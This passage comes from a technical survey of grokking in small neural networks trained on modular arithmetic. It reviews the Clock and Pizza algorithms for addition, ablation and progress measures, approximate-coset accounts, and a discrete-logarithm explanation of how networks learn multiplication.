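Even the 97% accuracy of Gromov's MLP might not mean that it had learned the polynomial. Changing the sign of both inputs also leaves x² + xy + y² unchanged, so most entries have the same value as three others. With 73% of the entries in the training set, a network that used all of these matches would get 98% of the held-out entries right from memory. Gromov noticed a large gap between training and test loss in this run and concluded that the network had not found all the right features. However, (2x + 3y)⁴ − x² also stays the same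 when both signs change, and the Maryland group's MLP got almost no benefit from that when trained on 50% of the entries.

### Later tests of the rule

Two 2026 studies tested the two halves of the rule more directly. *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took the addition table modulo 97 and randomly renamed its rows, columns and answers, which makes g₁, g₂ and h in the rule random permutations. The resulting tables look like noise when written as polynomials, with about 9,100 terms and degree 190.

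ReLU MLPs generalised in all 30 runs across ten such tables. As a control, the team trained networks on random tables in which each answer also appears once in every row and column. The polynomials for these control tables had the same degree and almost as many terms, but all 24 runs got less than 0.14% of the held-out entries right. The simplicity of the formula therefore can't be what makes a table learnable.

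These MLPs embed the two inputs separately, so renamed addition is the same problem for them as ordinary addition. Renaming does matter for transformers with a shared embedding, as with subtraction. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation*, 2x + 3y needed 40% of the table and 2x + y needed 50%, while x + y needed at most 30%.

Theory suggests that long training tends towards the weights with the smallest total size among those that fit the training entries by a fixed margin. Gu and colleagues also prove that, for addition and every other commutative group, all of these solutions generalise as the table grows, provided the share of entries used for training stays fixed, however small. The proof doesn't show that a particular training run reaches one of these solutions, and it doesn't cover polynomials such as x³ + xy² + y, whose tables are neither groups nor random.

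Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on half of the table for each of six operations modulo 97, with three seeds per operation. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and x² + y² generalised, while x² + xy + y² and x³ + xy did not. This is the division the rule suggests, but Xu tested only one training share, and results at higher shares make the division less clear.

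The "only if" half of the rule fails for one operation in the original survey. Modulo a prime, any function of two residues can be written as a polynomial, including Power and colleagues' mixed operation, which divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even. In its table, the row for x = 0 contains 49 zeros and the row for x = 1 contains none. Only two columns are alike, far too few to explain the difference, so the operation has neither the sum form nor the product form, yet the transformers learned it. The rule could be extended to tables that combine a few pieces of the right form, but nobody has yet tested how many pieces a network can handle.

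### Waves in transformers trained on polynomials

The transformers in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* learned all sums of equal powers from x² + y² to x⁷ + y⁷ with 30% of the table, and all powers of x + y up to the seventh. The team attributes the second result to "factorizable" polynomials being easier to learn. This term is misleading, because x² + xy + y² also factors, into (x + 36y)(x + 62y) modulo 97. The polynomial (x + y)² + x + y differs because it depends on the inputs only through their sum, as the Maryland rule requires. Powers of x − y were harder to learn, with (x − y)³ needing 50% of the table and (x − y)⁴ needing 70%.

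The team compared the answers in random training and test sets and found no significant difference between polynomials that generalised and those that didn't, so an uneven distribution of answers doesn't explain the failures.

They introduced two measures of the waves in a network's embedding, using the additive Fourier basis:

- **Fourier Frequency Density** is the proportion of waves that are more than half as strong as the strongest one, with sines and cosines compared separately. It is low when a few frequencies dominate.
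- **Fourier Coefficient Ratio** divides the weaker of the sine and cosine by the stronger at each frequency and averages the results. It is low when one of the two kinds dominates.

The density fell as networks generalised on addition and subtraction. It stayed at 1 on multiplication while the ratio fell, although these results depend on the order of the residues. Both measures fell on xy + y. The density didn't change on x² + xy + y², where networks did not generalise at a 30% share.

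The measures partly reflect symmetries of the operation. For example, the ratio dropped further for sums of even powers than for sums of odd ones. This is expected, because even powers give the same answers for x and −x, and an embedding that treats the two alike can't contain sine waves, which change sign between x and −x. A low ratio therefore doesn't show how the network computes its answer.

### Transplanting parts of trained networks

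The same team tested whether operations share a computation by transplanting parts of trained networks. They took either the embedding or everything between the embedding and the output layer, froze it, and trained the remaining weights on a new operation. This table gives the smallest training share at which networks generalised:

| New operation | From scratch | Embedding from addition | Embedding from multiplication | Middle layers from multiplication |
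|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + b, with b = y | 50% | 30% | never | 30% |
| xy + y | 50% | never | 40% | 30% |
| x² + xy + y² | 80% | 90% | 70% | never |
| x³ + xy | 90% | never | never | never |

Transplants helped with linear expressions and products but mostly hindered learning harder polynomials. Middle layers trained on multiplication speed up learning addition, and vice versa, which makes sense if both operations combine waves the same way and differ only in how the embedding orders the residues.

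A failed transplant is weak evidence about whether two operations share a method, because middle layers trained on subtraction couldn't be reused even for subtraction with a new embedding. The new embedding has to match the frozen weights closely, and training may not find such a match even where one exists. Networks with a frozen random embedding still learned addition, subtraction and multiplication, so freezing is not always harmful.

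### Training on several operations at once

A single network trained on addition, subtraction and multiplication together failed to generalise from 30% of each table, although 30% is enough for each operation alone. With a larger share, it generalised on all three, though it improved more slowly on multiplication.

Training on other mixtures of polynomials also helped. With 30% of each table as training data, the network generalised on x² + xy + y² when it also trained on x² + y² and (x + y)². These two add up to twice x² + xy + y², so a network that has learned both needs only to average them. No one has checked whether the network does this. Adding (x + y)³ to the training data raised accuracy on x³ + xy and x³ + xy² + y, but accuracy levelled off well below 100%.

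Xu found that a two-layer transformer with a separate output layer for each task could learn addition, multiplication and x² + y² together from half of each table. It generalised on them in that order, after 17,900, 24,800 and 30,500 steps. Sharing a network slowed the learning of these easy operations, which each took fewer than 5,000 steps alone, but x² + xy + y² was learned only when it shared a network with other operations.

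## Reading trained weights: addition modulo a prime

The weights of the networks in the last section were chosen by hand to add residues using waves. Nanda and colleagues instead trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, waited until it had grokked, and worked out from its weights how it computes the sum. They call the method Fourier multiplication, but it is better known as the Clock algorithm, the name Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) use in *The Clock and the Pizza*. On a clock face, a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because adding hours means adding angles. The network also adds angles, but it uses several circles at once, each with 113 positions.

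### From symbols to angles

Residue a sits at the angle wa on a circle of frequency k, where w = 2πk/113. For example, 60 + 70 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113, so at frequency 14 the sum sits at the angle 17w, with w = 28π/113.

1. **Embedding.** The embedding matrix contains only six frequencies of noticeable strength, and the later layers make significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are the key frequencies. For each one, the embedding supplies the cosine and sine of the input's angle. At frequency 14, residue 60 has the angle 156.1° and residue 70 has 242.1°.
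2. **Adding the angles.** Attention and the MLP combine these waves according to two school identities:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
   In the example, the first gives (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.786. This is the cosine of 38.2°, the position of 17 on this circle.
3. **Comparing with each candidate.** The output weights for a candidate answer c hold cos(wc) and sin(wc). Multiplying them by the two results of step 2 and adding gives cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.
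4. **Adding the frequencies.** The logit of c is a weighted sum over the five key frequencies:
   logit(c) ≈ Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113)

Steps 3 and 4 need only fixed weights. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies a value that depends on a by one that depends on b, which a weighted sum can't do.

Attention can, because the weights it gives to a and b themselves depend on the inputs. Each head in this network divides its attention almost entirely between a and b. The share that goes to a is close to ½ + u(a) − u(b), where u is a wave of a single frequency, and b gets the rest. If V(a) stands for what the head copies from a, its output is

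½(V(a) + V(b)) + (u(a) − u(b))·(V(a) − V(b)).

Multiplying out the second part gives terms such as u(a)·V(b), which are the products that the identities require.

Only two of the four heads work this way, one for frequency 35 and one for 52. The other two copy the same content with opposite shares, so their products cancel and their outputs sum to V(a) + V(b). Nanda and colleagues think these two heads only strengthen the waves that weight decay keeps small in the embedding.

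For frequencies 14, 41 and 42, the products must therefore come from the ReLU neurons. Nanda and colleagues did not work out how the neurons form them, but they found that for 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made of waves of one frequency and their products explains over 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. The weights that lead from the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. When the team combined the neurons' outputs using these weights, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the results.

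### Why one frequency is not enough

As in Gromov's construction, a single wave puts the right answer only just ahead of its closest rivals. This table scores four candidates for 60 + 70, with equal weights for all frequencies:

| Candidate | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | Both | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 16 | 0.712 | −0.367 | 0.35 | −1.97 |
| 9 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.01 | 1.40 |
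| 1 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 1.96 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14, moving eight residues turns the angle through 112/113 of a full circle, so 9 scores almost the same as the correct answer, 17. Frequency 35 separates the two completely. The highest-scoring wrong answer is then 1, which scores high at both frequencies. With all five frequencies, 1 is still the highest-scoring wrong answer, but it scores barely half as much as 17.

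The waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel at wrong ones, so their sum is largest at the right answer. It doesn't matter much which frequencies the network uses, as long as there are a few. In four more runs with different random seeds, the networks each had three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run.

### Deleting parts of the network

To test this explanation, Nanda and colleagues replaced or deleted parts of the network and measured the loss again. Random guessing would give a loss of 4.73.

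| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten key waves in the neurons' output | 1.2 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.7 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete the ten key waves from the neurons' output | 5.27 |

Deleting any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the waves slightly improved the network's performance, so the rest is probably leftover noise.

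This is strong evidence for one network. The team then repeated the fits on networks trained on other shares of the table, with two layers, or with the moduli 53 and 109. They concluded that every network trained with weight decay that generalised uses some version of the algorithm. But the formula explains 99% of the variance in the logits of a network trained on 70% of the table and only 64% for one trained on 80%, which had just two key frequencies. The second network also answered almost every question correctly, so a good part of what determines its logits remains unexplained.

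### Following the waves through training

Once they knew the key frequencies of the finished network, Nanda and colleagues could look for them in copies saved earlier in training. They defined two measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except a constant and the waves of a + b at the key frequencies. It is low if the waves alone already give good answers, even when memorised material hides this in the full network.
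- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training entries after deleting only those waves. It stays low if the network answers from memory and rises as its answers come to depend on the waves.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | begins to fall | stays high |
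| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

For 8,000 epochs, training and test loss hardly moved, but the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with computed ones. Test accuracy jumped only in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removed the memorised material that had interfered with the waves. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the waves did not form.

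All five seeds finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases varied in length. The two measures can't forecast when the jump will come. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely in grokking, but that they typically derive the measures by analysing the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues mention a variant that computes excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and takes the highest. This variant doesn't require knowing the final frequencies, but one still has to know that the network will use waves.

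### Pizza: averaging instead of multiplying

Zhong and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 59 with attention that couldn't multiply the two embeddings. They fixed every attention weight at the same value, so attention always added the embeddings in equal parts. The network still learned the whole addition table, and its embeddings still formed circles.

On a clock face, the average of two hour positions is the midpoint between them, which lies inside the circle. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4 on a clock. Their midpoints lie on one line through the centre, pointing either to 2 o'clock or to 8 o'clock. Every other sum has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza. The network has to determine which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint.

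In formulas, the midpoint of two inputs is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) ).

The direction contains half of the wanted angle, so the network has to double it. Doubling also merges the two ends of each line, since twice 2 is 4 and twice 8 is 16, which is 4 on a clock. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. At each frequency, the logit for c then comes out as

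|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the Clock's logit. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are, which makes the method weak when they lie on opposite sides of the circle, like 5 and 11 on a clock face. Their midpoint is then at the centre and gives no information about their sum. With a prime modulus no two residues are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite.

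Using several circles helps because inputs opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the network's embedding to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and the errors occurred at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. On the single circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

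### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues use two measures to classify a trained network:

- **Gradient symmetricity** compares the effect of a small change in a's embedding with the effect of the same change in b's. The two effects are the same if the network only uses the average of the embeddings. They generally differ if it multiplies them.
- **Distance irrelevance** looks at the logits of right answers. It divides their typical spread among pairs with the same a − b by their spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that a − b almost determines the logit, as in a Pizza.

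| | Learned attention (Clock) | Constant attention (Pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

High gradient symmetry is largely expected in a network with constant attention, because the network adds the two embeddings before doing anything else. Zhong and colleagues treat distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a Pizza and use asymmetric gradients mainly to recognise a Clock.

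To find where networks switch between the two methods, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate. At 0 all attention weights are constant, at 1 the network uses its learned attention, and in between it uses a mixture. (Yip and colleagues, discussed below, reverse this scale.) As the rate rose, one-layer networks of width 128 switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width benefits the linear layers more than attention, because each attention weight is a single number regardless of the network's width. Some networks near the boundary may use both methods, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

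These results cover only a minority of the networks that learned the table, those whose embeddings formed nearly perfect circles. About 34% of the successful one-layer networks met this condition, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. In others, the embeddings formed lines or Lissajous-like curves, the looping figures made by plotting waves of different frequencies against each other. Some of these networks may therefore still compute with waves, but Zhong and colleagues left them for later study.

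### How ReLU neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues aimed to explain the doubling from the weights alone. They studied networks with constant attention, again modulo 59.

Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase φ. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, its output is ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)). Its weight on candidate c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), so the output phase is twice the input phase. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, this relation held almost exactly (R² above 0.99 at the frequency they plotted), and the phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle, about three degrees apart.

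The doubled phase picks out the right wave. Cutting off the negative half of a cosine wave leaves a shape that contains a wave of twice the frequency, along with a constant, the original wave and some faster ones. When one adds up neurons with evenly spread phases, everything except the wave of twice the frequency cancels. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, the sum becomes an integral with an exact value:

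∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

This is close to Gromov's construction, where the output phase must equal the sum of the two input phases. Here a and b share one embedding and get equal attention, so both have phase φ and the sum is 2φ.

A network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, one per neuron. The error depends on how steep the curve is and how wide the rectangles are. Yip and colleagues can therefore bound the error for all inputs by sorting the neurons' phases and measuring the gaps between them. The computation this takes grows with the number of neurons plus the modulus, whereas checking every input directly requires running the MLP on all 59² pairs.

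They use this saving as a test of understanding, reasoning that an explanation that only lists what the MLP does for each input can't reduce the computation the check needs. They aim for "non-vacuous" bounds, meaning that the error is smaller than the typical size of the integral. A network could meet this standard and still rank a wrong answer first, because on a single circle modulo 59, the answers closest in angle to the right one score 99.4% as high.

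The same study explains why these networks' logits look more like a Clock's than the Pizza formula predicts. Zhong and colleagues had noticed that each main circle has an accompanying circle of twice the frequency. On that circle, averaging the inputs gives cos(w(a−b)) times the waves of w(a+b), so the angle needs no doubling. With a minus sign, this contribution is most positive when the inputs are opposite on the main circle. If it is 0.4 times as strong as the main one, the combined factor for inputs 0°, 90° and 180° apart is 0.6, 0.71 and 0.4, instead of 1, 0.71 and 0.

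The two teams differ on how much this matters. Zhong and colleagues found that the accompanying circles in the network they examined reached only 16.7% accuracy by themselves, and concluded that these circles contribute little to the final predictions. But if the accompanying circles correct the main ones, they would not be expected to work well alone. If the correction is strong, it also hides the dependence on a − b, so distance irrelevance could misclassify a Pizza as a Clock.

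### Approximate remainders

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a calculation with a composite modulus into smaller ones. For example, 40 + 50 is 24 modulo 66, and two remainders are enough to find this. The answer leaves remainder 0 on division by 6, so it is one of 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 and so on. It leaves remainder 2 on division by 11, so it is one of 2, 13, 24, 35, 46 and 57. Only 24 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of residues equally spaced round the circle.

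A wave of frequency 11 modulo 66 repeats every six residues, so a neuron with this frequency responds in the same way to all members of the first list. A prime modulus has no such lists, but at frequency 14 modulo 113, the residues 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 have almost the same angle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. At frequency 35, the corresponding set around 17 is 46, 88, 17, 59 and 101, and the two sets have only 17 in common. In this account, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and adding the logits picks out the residue that the cosets share.

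They also calculate how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network draws its frequencies at random and weights them equally. For modulus 113, their theorem implies that with four frequencies, the right answer scores 4 and has at least an even chance of beating every other answer by more than 0.4. For a modulus of a million, 12 frequencies would be enough for a proportional margin. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In their experiments, the number of frequencies that networks learned grew the same way, both in MLPs and in transformers with constant or learned attention.

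The evidence covers MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, many training settings, and both prime and composite moduli.

- **Neurons as waves.** In the first layer of every architecture, most neurons were close to a sum of one wave in a and one in b, with the same frequency. Replacing neurons with fitted waves usually left accuracy unchanged. In deeper transformer layers, the fit also needed waves in a + b.
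- **Number of frequencies.** MLPs with one hidden layer and no embedding used nearly all possible frequencies, as in Gromov's construction. Adding either a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduced them to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why.
- **Exact cosets.** Modulo 66, all architectures preferred frequencies that share a factor with the modulus, which give exact cosets.

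The last result is the most specific support for the comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem, but it is only a tendency. McCracken and colleagues initially expected networks to use the exact theorem for composite moduli. They found that networks often learned just one frequency that gives exact cosets, along with several that do not, and that both kinds of neuron behaved alike.

### One algorithm or two?

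McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a template, and compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. In that sense it covers both Clock and Pizza. But the template doesn't specify how a network gets from waves in a and b to a wave in a + b, which is where the two methods differ. It also doesn't predict that a Pizza's logits depend on a − b. The approximate Chinese remainder account is therefore a coarser description that is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' distinction.

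Some of its terms are also very broad. An approximate coset can be of any length, and a cosine wave is positive on about half of all residues, so a neuron that is a wave is almost automatically active on an approximate coset. The substantial findings are that the neurons are waves in so many architectures and that the number of frequencies grows so slowly.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) goes further and proposes that four architectures, including those behind Clock and Pizza, do not learn fundamentally different solutions. Two residues give two angles, which together mark a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the angles maps the torus to a circle, and the study's hypothesis is that the architectures break this map into steps in different ways. But any network that turns two circular embeddings into a circular representation of their sum has to approximate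 this map, so sharing it is little evidence of a shared method. Whether the steps differ enough to count as separate algorithms depends on what one wants to explain. For example, predicting which inputs a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it is a Clock or a Pizza.

There is better evidence that the Clock and the Pizza are less distinct in practice than in theory. McCracken and colleagues found that first-layer neurons receive a sum of waves even in transformers with learned attention, which suggests that these networks do much of the multiplying in the MLP. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the original example of a Clock, multiplies in its attention heads at only two of its five key frequencies. At the other three, attention adds the waves, as in a Pizza.

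Its outputs at those three frequencies still look more like a Clock's. If the neurons followed the Pizza formula exactly, a plain wave in a + b would explain about 81% of the variance in their combined output, and variation in the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| would account for the rest. Nanda and colleagues measured 93% to 97%. At these frequencies the network combines its inputs roughly as a Pizza does but produces logits close to a Clock's, so it doesn't fit neatly into either class.

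An image generator provides a clearer case of multiplication by attention. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer diffusion transformer, which produces images by removing noise step by step. Given pictures of two letters that stood for residues modulo 23, the network had to draw the letter for their sum. They trained it on 90% of the pairs and kept (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side of the split, so it could not get held-out answers by swapping the inputs. When each residue had one fixed picture, the network memorised first and generalised much later.

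The network's attention weights and the content that attention copies both contained mainly four frequencies, 1, 3, 7 and 9. At the input to the MLP, before any neuron had acted, products of waves in a and b already dominated and the separate waves had largely disappeared. The products also had the signs and pairings that the angle-addition identities require. This is what one would expect if attention does the multiplying. The evidence for this step comes from fitting waves to the network's activity, so it is less direct than the evidence from Nanda and colleagues' deletions.

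Other recent work mostly takes the earlier explanations as settled. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses the Clock as the known mechanism in an experiment on transfer between languages. Each "language" has its own symbols for the residues, and all of them share one transformer. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock*, the approximate Chinese remainder account unified all known addition algorithms. It does give them a common template, but a network that fits the template can still be a Clock, a Pizza or a mixture of the two.

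## Reading trained weights: multiplication modulo a prime

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* reports that transformers trained on multiplication modulo 97 use all frequencies about equally, both in the embedding and in the weights from the neurons to the logits. This is unexpected because multiplication modulo a prime, apart from zero, has the same structure as modular addition, and the addition networks rely on a few key frequencies. Cosine waves were stronger than sine waves throughout. The pattern was much the same modulo 59 and 113. The researchers didn't try to derive the algorithm.

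Nguyen argues in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that such a network uses only a few waves, but that they look like many if one lists the residues in the wrong order. The code printed in the Tokyo paper does measure waves over the residues in their ordinary order, from 0 to 96.

### One embedding in two orders

Nguyen used the network and training settings of Nanda and colleagues and changed only the task, to multiplication modulo 113 without zero. The multiplication table then has 112² = 12,544 entries, and Nguyen trained on 3,763 of them (30%). The network had memorised these by about epoch 500. Test loss stayed high at first, then dropped suddenly between epochs 9,000 and 14,000, and test accuracy reached 100%.

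Nguyen then measured the strength of each frequency in the embedding twice, once with the residues in ordinary order and once in order of their discrete logarithms to base 3. A frequency's strength is the combined size of its sine and cosine parts over all 128 coordinates.

| Measure | Ordinary order | Logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Effective number of frequencies, out of 56 | 52.7 | 4.1 |
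| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons tuned to one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's energy at its strongest frequency | 5% | 93% |

The Gini coefficient is better known as a measure of income inequality. If x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ are the strengths in increasing order, it is

G = Σ (2i − n − 1)·xᵢ / (n · Σ xᵢ).

The coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a single frequency has all the strength. Four equal peaks with nothing at the other 52 frequencies would give 0.93. A value of 0.58 can still occur with four dominant peaks, because small remainders at the other frequencies lower the coefficient quickly. If each had 4% of a peak's strength, the coefficient would be about 0.58, and the four peaks would still hold 98% of the energy (the squared strength).

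The second row fits this estimate, which is the number of equally strong frequencies that would give a spectrum this concentrated. A frequency is key if it is more than five times as strong as the median frequency. Nguyen found four key frequencies, numbered 2, 8, 47 and 56, and using a different generator would only renumber them.

Nguyen recorded each neuron's output on all 12,544 input pairs and looked for waves along both inputs. A neuron counts as tuned if more than 85% of its energy is at one frequency. When Nguyen plotted the outputs with both inputs in logarithm order, diagonal stripes appeared, which means the output depends largely on the sum of the two logarithms.

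Nguyen also reports that the embedding has an effective rank of 10.3, a figure that doesn't depend on the order of the residues. This means about ten directions account for most of the differences between the embedding's 112 vectors. Keeping the waves of all 56 frequencies separate would take 111 directions, while the four key frequencies need seven. The low rank alone makes it unlikely that the network uses every frequency as a separate feature.

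### Why a few waves look like many

Modulo 7, the slowest cosine wave in logarithm order looked irregular in ordinary order, with the values 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1 for the residues 1 to 6. The matching sine wave has the values 0, 0.87, 0.87, −0.87, −0.87, 0. To measure how much of an ordinary sine wave each list contains, we multiply the list by that wave, residue by residue, add up the products and ignore the sign of the total. Ordinary cosine waves contribute nothing, because they have equal values at a and −a, while both lists have opposite values there.

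| Ordinary frequency | Cosine wave in logarithm order | Matching sine wave | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 2.44 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 2.11 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 2.62 | 0.33 | 2.65 |

The last column gives the combined strength, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared strengths. It is √7 in every row, so a pair of waves with a single frequency in logarithm order contains all frequencies in ordinary order, at exactly equal strength.

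The same happens for every prime p. We can write the cosine and sine together as one complex number, χ(a) = cos(2πk·log(a)/(p−1)) + i·sin(2πk·log(a)/(p−1)), which is a character of the multiplicative group. Its component at ordinary frequency m is a Gauss sum:

G(m) = Σ χ(a)·e^(2πima/p), summed over the non-zero residues a.

For every character except the constant one, this sum has magnitude √p at every non-zero m, for the following reasons:

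1. Replacing frequency 1 with frequency m has the same effect as multiplying every residue by m. Multiplication by m adds the same constant to every logarithm, which only turns χ by a fixed angle. So G(m) has the same magnitude as G(1).
2. At m = 0, the sum is zero, because the values of χ cancel.
3. The squared magnitudes of all p components add up to p times the sum of |χ(a)|², which is p(p − 1). The p − 1 non-zero frequencies share this equally, so each has a squared magnitude of p.

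Nguyen explains the flat spectrum more loosely, without this identity, by pointing out that the discrete logarithm scrambles the order of the residues. The identity applies quite directly to the Tokyo team's measurement, because their waves repeat every p steps. It covers every embedding except that of zero.

It describes Nguyen's measurement closely but not exactly. Because Nguyen leaves out zero, the additive transform has length 112 instead of 113, so multiplying the residues by m modulo 113 no longer turns one of its waves into another. The waves in a trained embedding also differ in strength and overlap, so even a transform of length 113 would be somewhat uneven. The measured Gini coefficient of 0.07 is therefore about what one would expect, rather than exactly 0.

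The algebra also suggests a reason for the stronger cosine waves, which Nguyen doesn't discuss. The logarithm of −1 is (p − 1)/2, so a wave with an even frequency in logarithm order has the same value at a and −a. In ordinary order, such a wave contains only cosines, while a wave with an odd frequency contains only sines. A network with mostly even key frequencies would therefore have all frequencies present and stronger cosines, as the Tokyo team describes.

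Three of Nguyen's four key frequencies are even, which may not be chance. McCracken and colleagues' networks, trained on addition modulo 66, more often learned frequencies that share a factor with the modulus. Here the equivalent modulus, p − 1, is always even, so every even frequency shares a factor of 2 with it. Testing this explanation would require reordering the Tokyo networks' embeddings, which no one seems to have done.

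### From embedding to logits

In Nguyen's account, the network multiplies using the Clock, but with logarithms instead of residues. For example, 17·40 = 680, which is 2 modulo 113. The base-3 logarithms of 17, 40 and 2 modulo 113 are 5, 7 and 12, and 5 + 7 = 12.

1. **Embedding.** For each key frequency k, the vector for a holds the cosine and sine of the angle 2πk·log(a)/112. At frequency 47, the number 17 sits at 35.4° and 40 at 337.5°.
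2. **Adding the angles.** Attention and the MLP combine the waves according to the angle-addition identities. The angles add up to 372.9°, which is the same as 12.9°, the position of 2.
3. **Scoring.** The output weights for each candidate c hold the waves of log(c). Comparing them with the result of step 2 gives
   logit(c) ≈ Σ Aₖ cos(2πk(log(a) + log(b) − log(c))/112),
   where Aₖ is the weight of frequency k.

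Training places the symbols around circles in an order given by their discrete logarithms, which makes their products easy to find. The embedding is a lookup table that stores these positions, so no step in this process computes a logarithm.

Frequency 56 is simpler than the others. Its wave is +1 for even logarithms and −1 for odd ones, so it only distinguishes squares from non-squares modulo 113. Neither 17 nor 40 is a square, but their product is, because 17 × 40 and 51² both leave remainder 2 when divided by 113.

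The next table scores four candidates for 17·40 at each key frequency. The totals assume equal weights, because Nguyen doesn't report the actual ones.

| Candidate | Logarithm | Frequency 2 | Frequency 8 | Frequency 47 | Frequency 56 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 18 | 14 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 3.13 |
| 111 | 68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
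| 94 | 43 | −0.94 | 0.22 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.72 |

Under this assumption, the highest-scoring wrong answers are the numbers whose logarithms differ from that of the right answer by 2, such as 18. Nguyen describes the four frequencies as incommensurate, but 2, 8 and 56 all divide 112, so their waves repeat exactly every 56, 14 and 2 steps. All three waves have the same value for 2 as for 111, which is −2 modulo 113, so only frequency 47 can separate a number from its negative.

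### What Nguyen's evidence leaves open

If Nguyen's formula is right, deleting frequency 47 from the logits would make every right answer tie with its negative, and accuracy should fall to about 50%. A very different result would mean that the weaker frequencies matter or that the formula is incomplete. Nguyen does not report this test or any other deletion, so the evidence that the network uses these waves is weaker than it is for addition, where Nanda and colleagues did delete the key waves.

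The paper also doesn't show where the network multiplies the waves. Nguyen states in the appendix that attention and the MLP together approximately carry out the identities, but doesn't apply the measures that Zhong and colleagues use to tell a Clock from a Pizza. A few strong waves in the embedding, and neurons tuned to single frequencies, are consistent with either method.

The key frequencies give some evidence against a pure Pizza. Of these, only frequency 47 can separate a product from its negative, but at that frequency a and −a lie exactly opposite each other, where a Pizza gets no information. A Pizza with only the key frequencies could not distinguish the two answers for the 112 pairs (a, −a), yet Nguyen reports perfect test accuracy. The network must get the missing information either by multiplying waves, as a Clock does, or from the weak frequencies.

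The main results come from one network in a short workshop paper. Nguyen reports that follow-up experiments found sparse spectra for ten primes between 59 and 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. Nguyen calls the mechanism universal across several seeds for the prime 113, but reports it in only about 80% of them. Nguyen doesn't say how many seeds were tested, or whether the rest failed to generalise or found another method.

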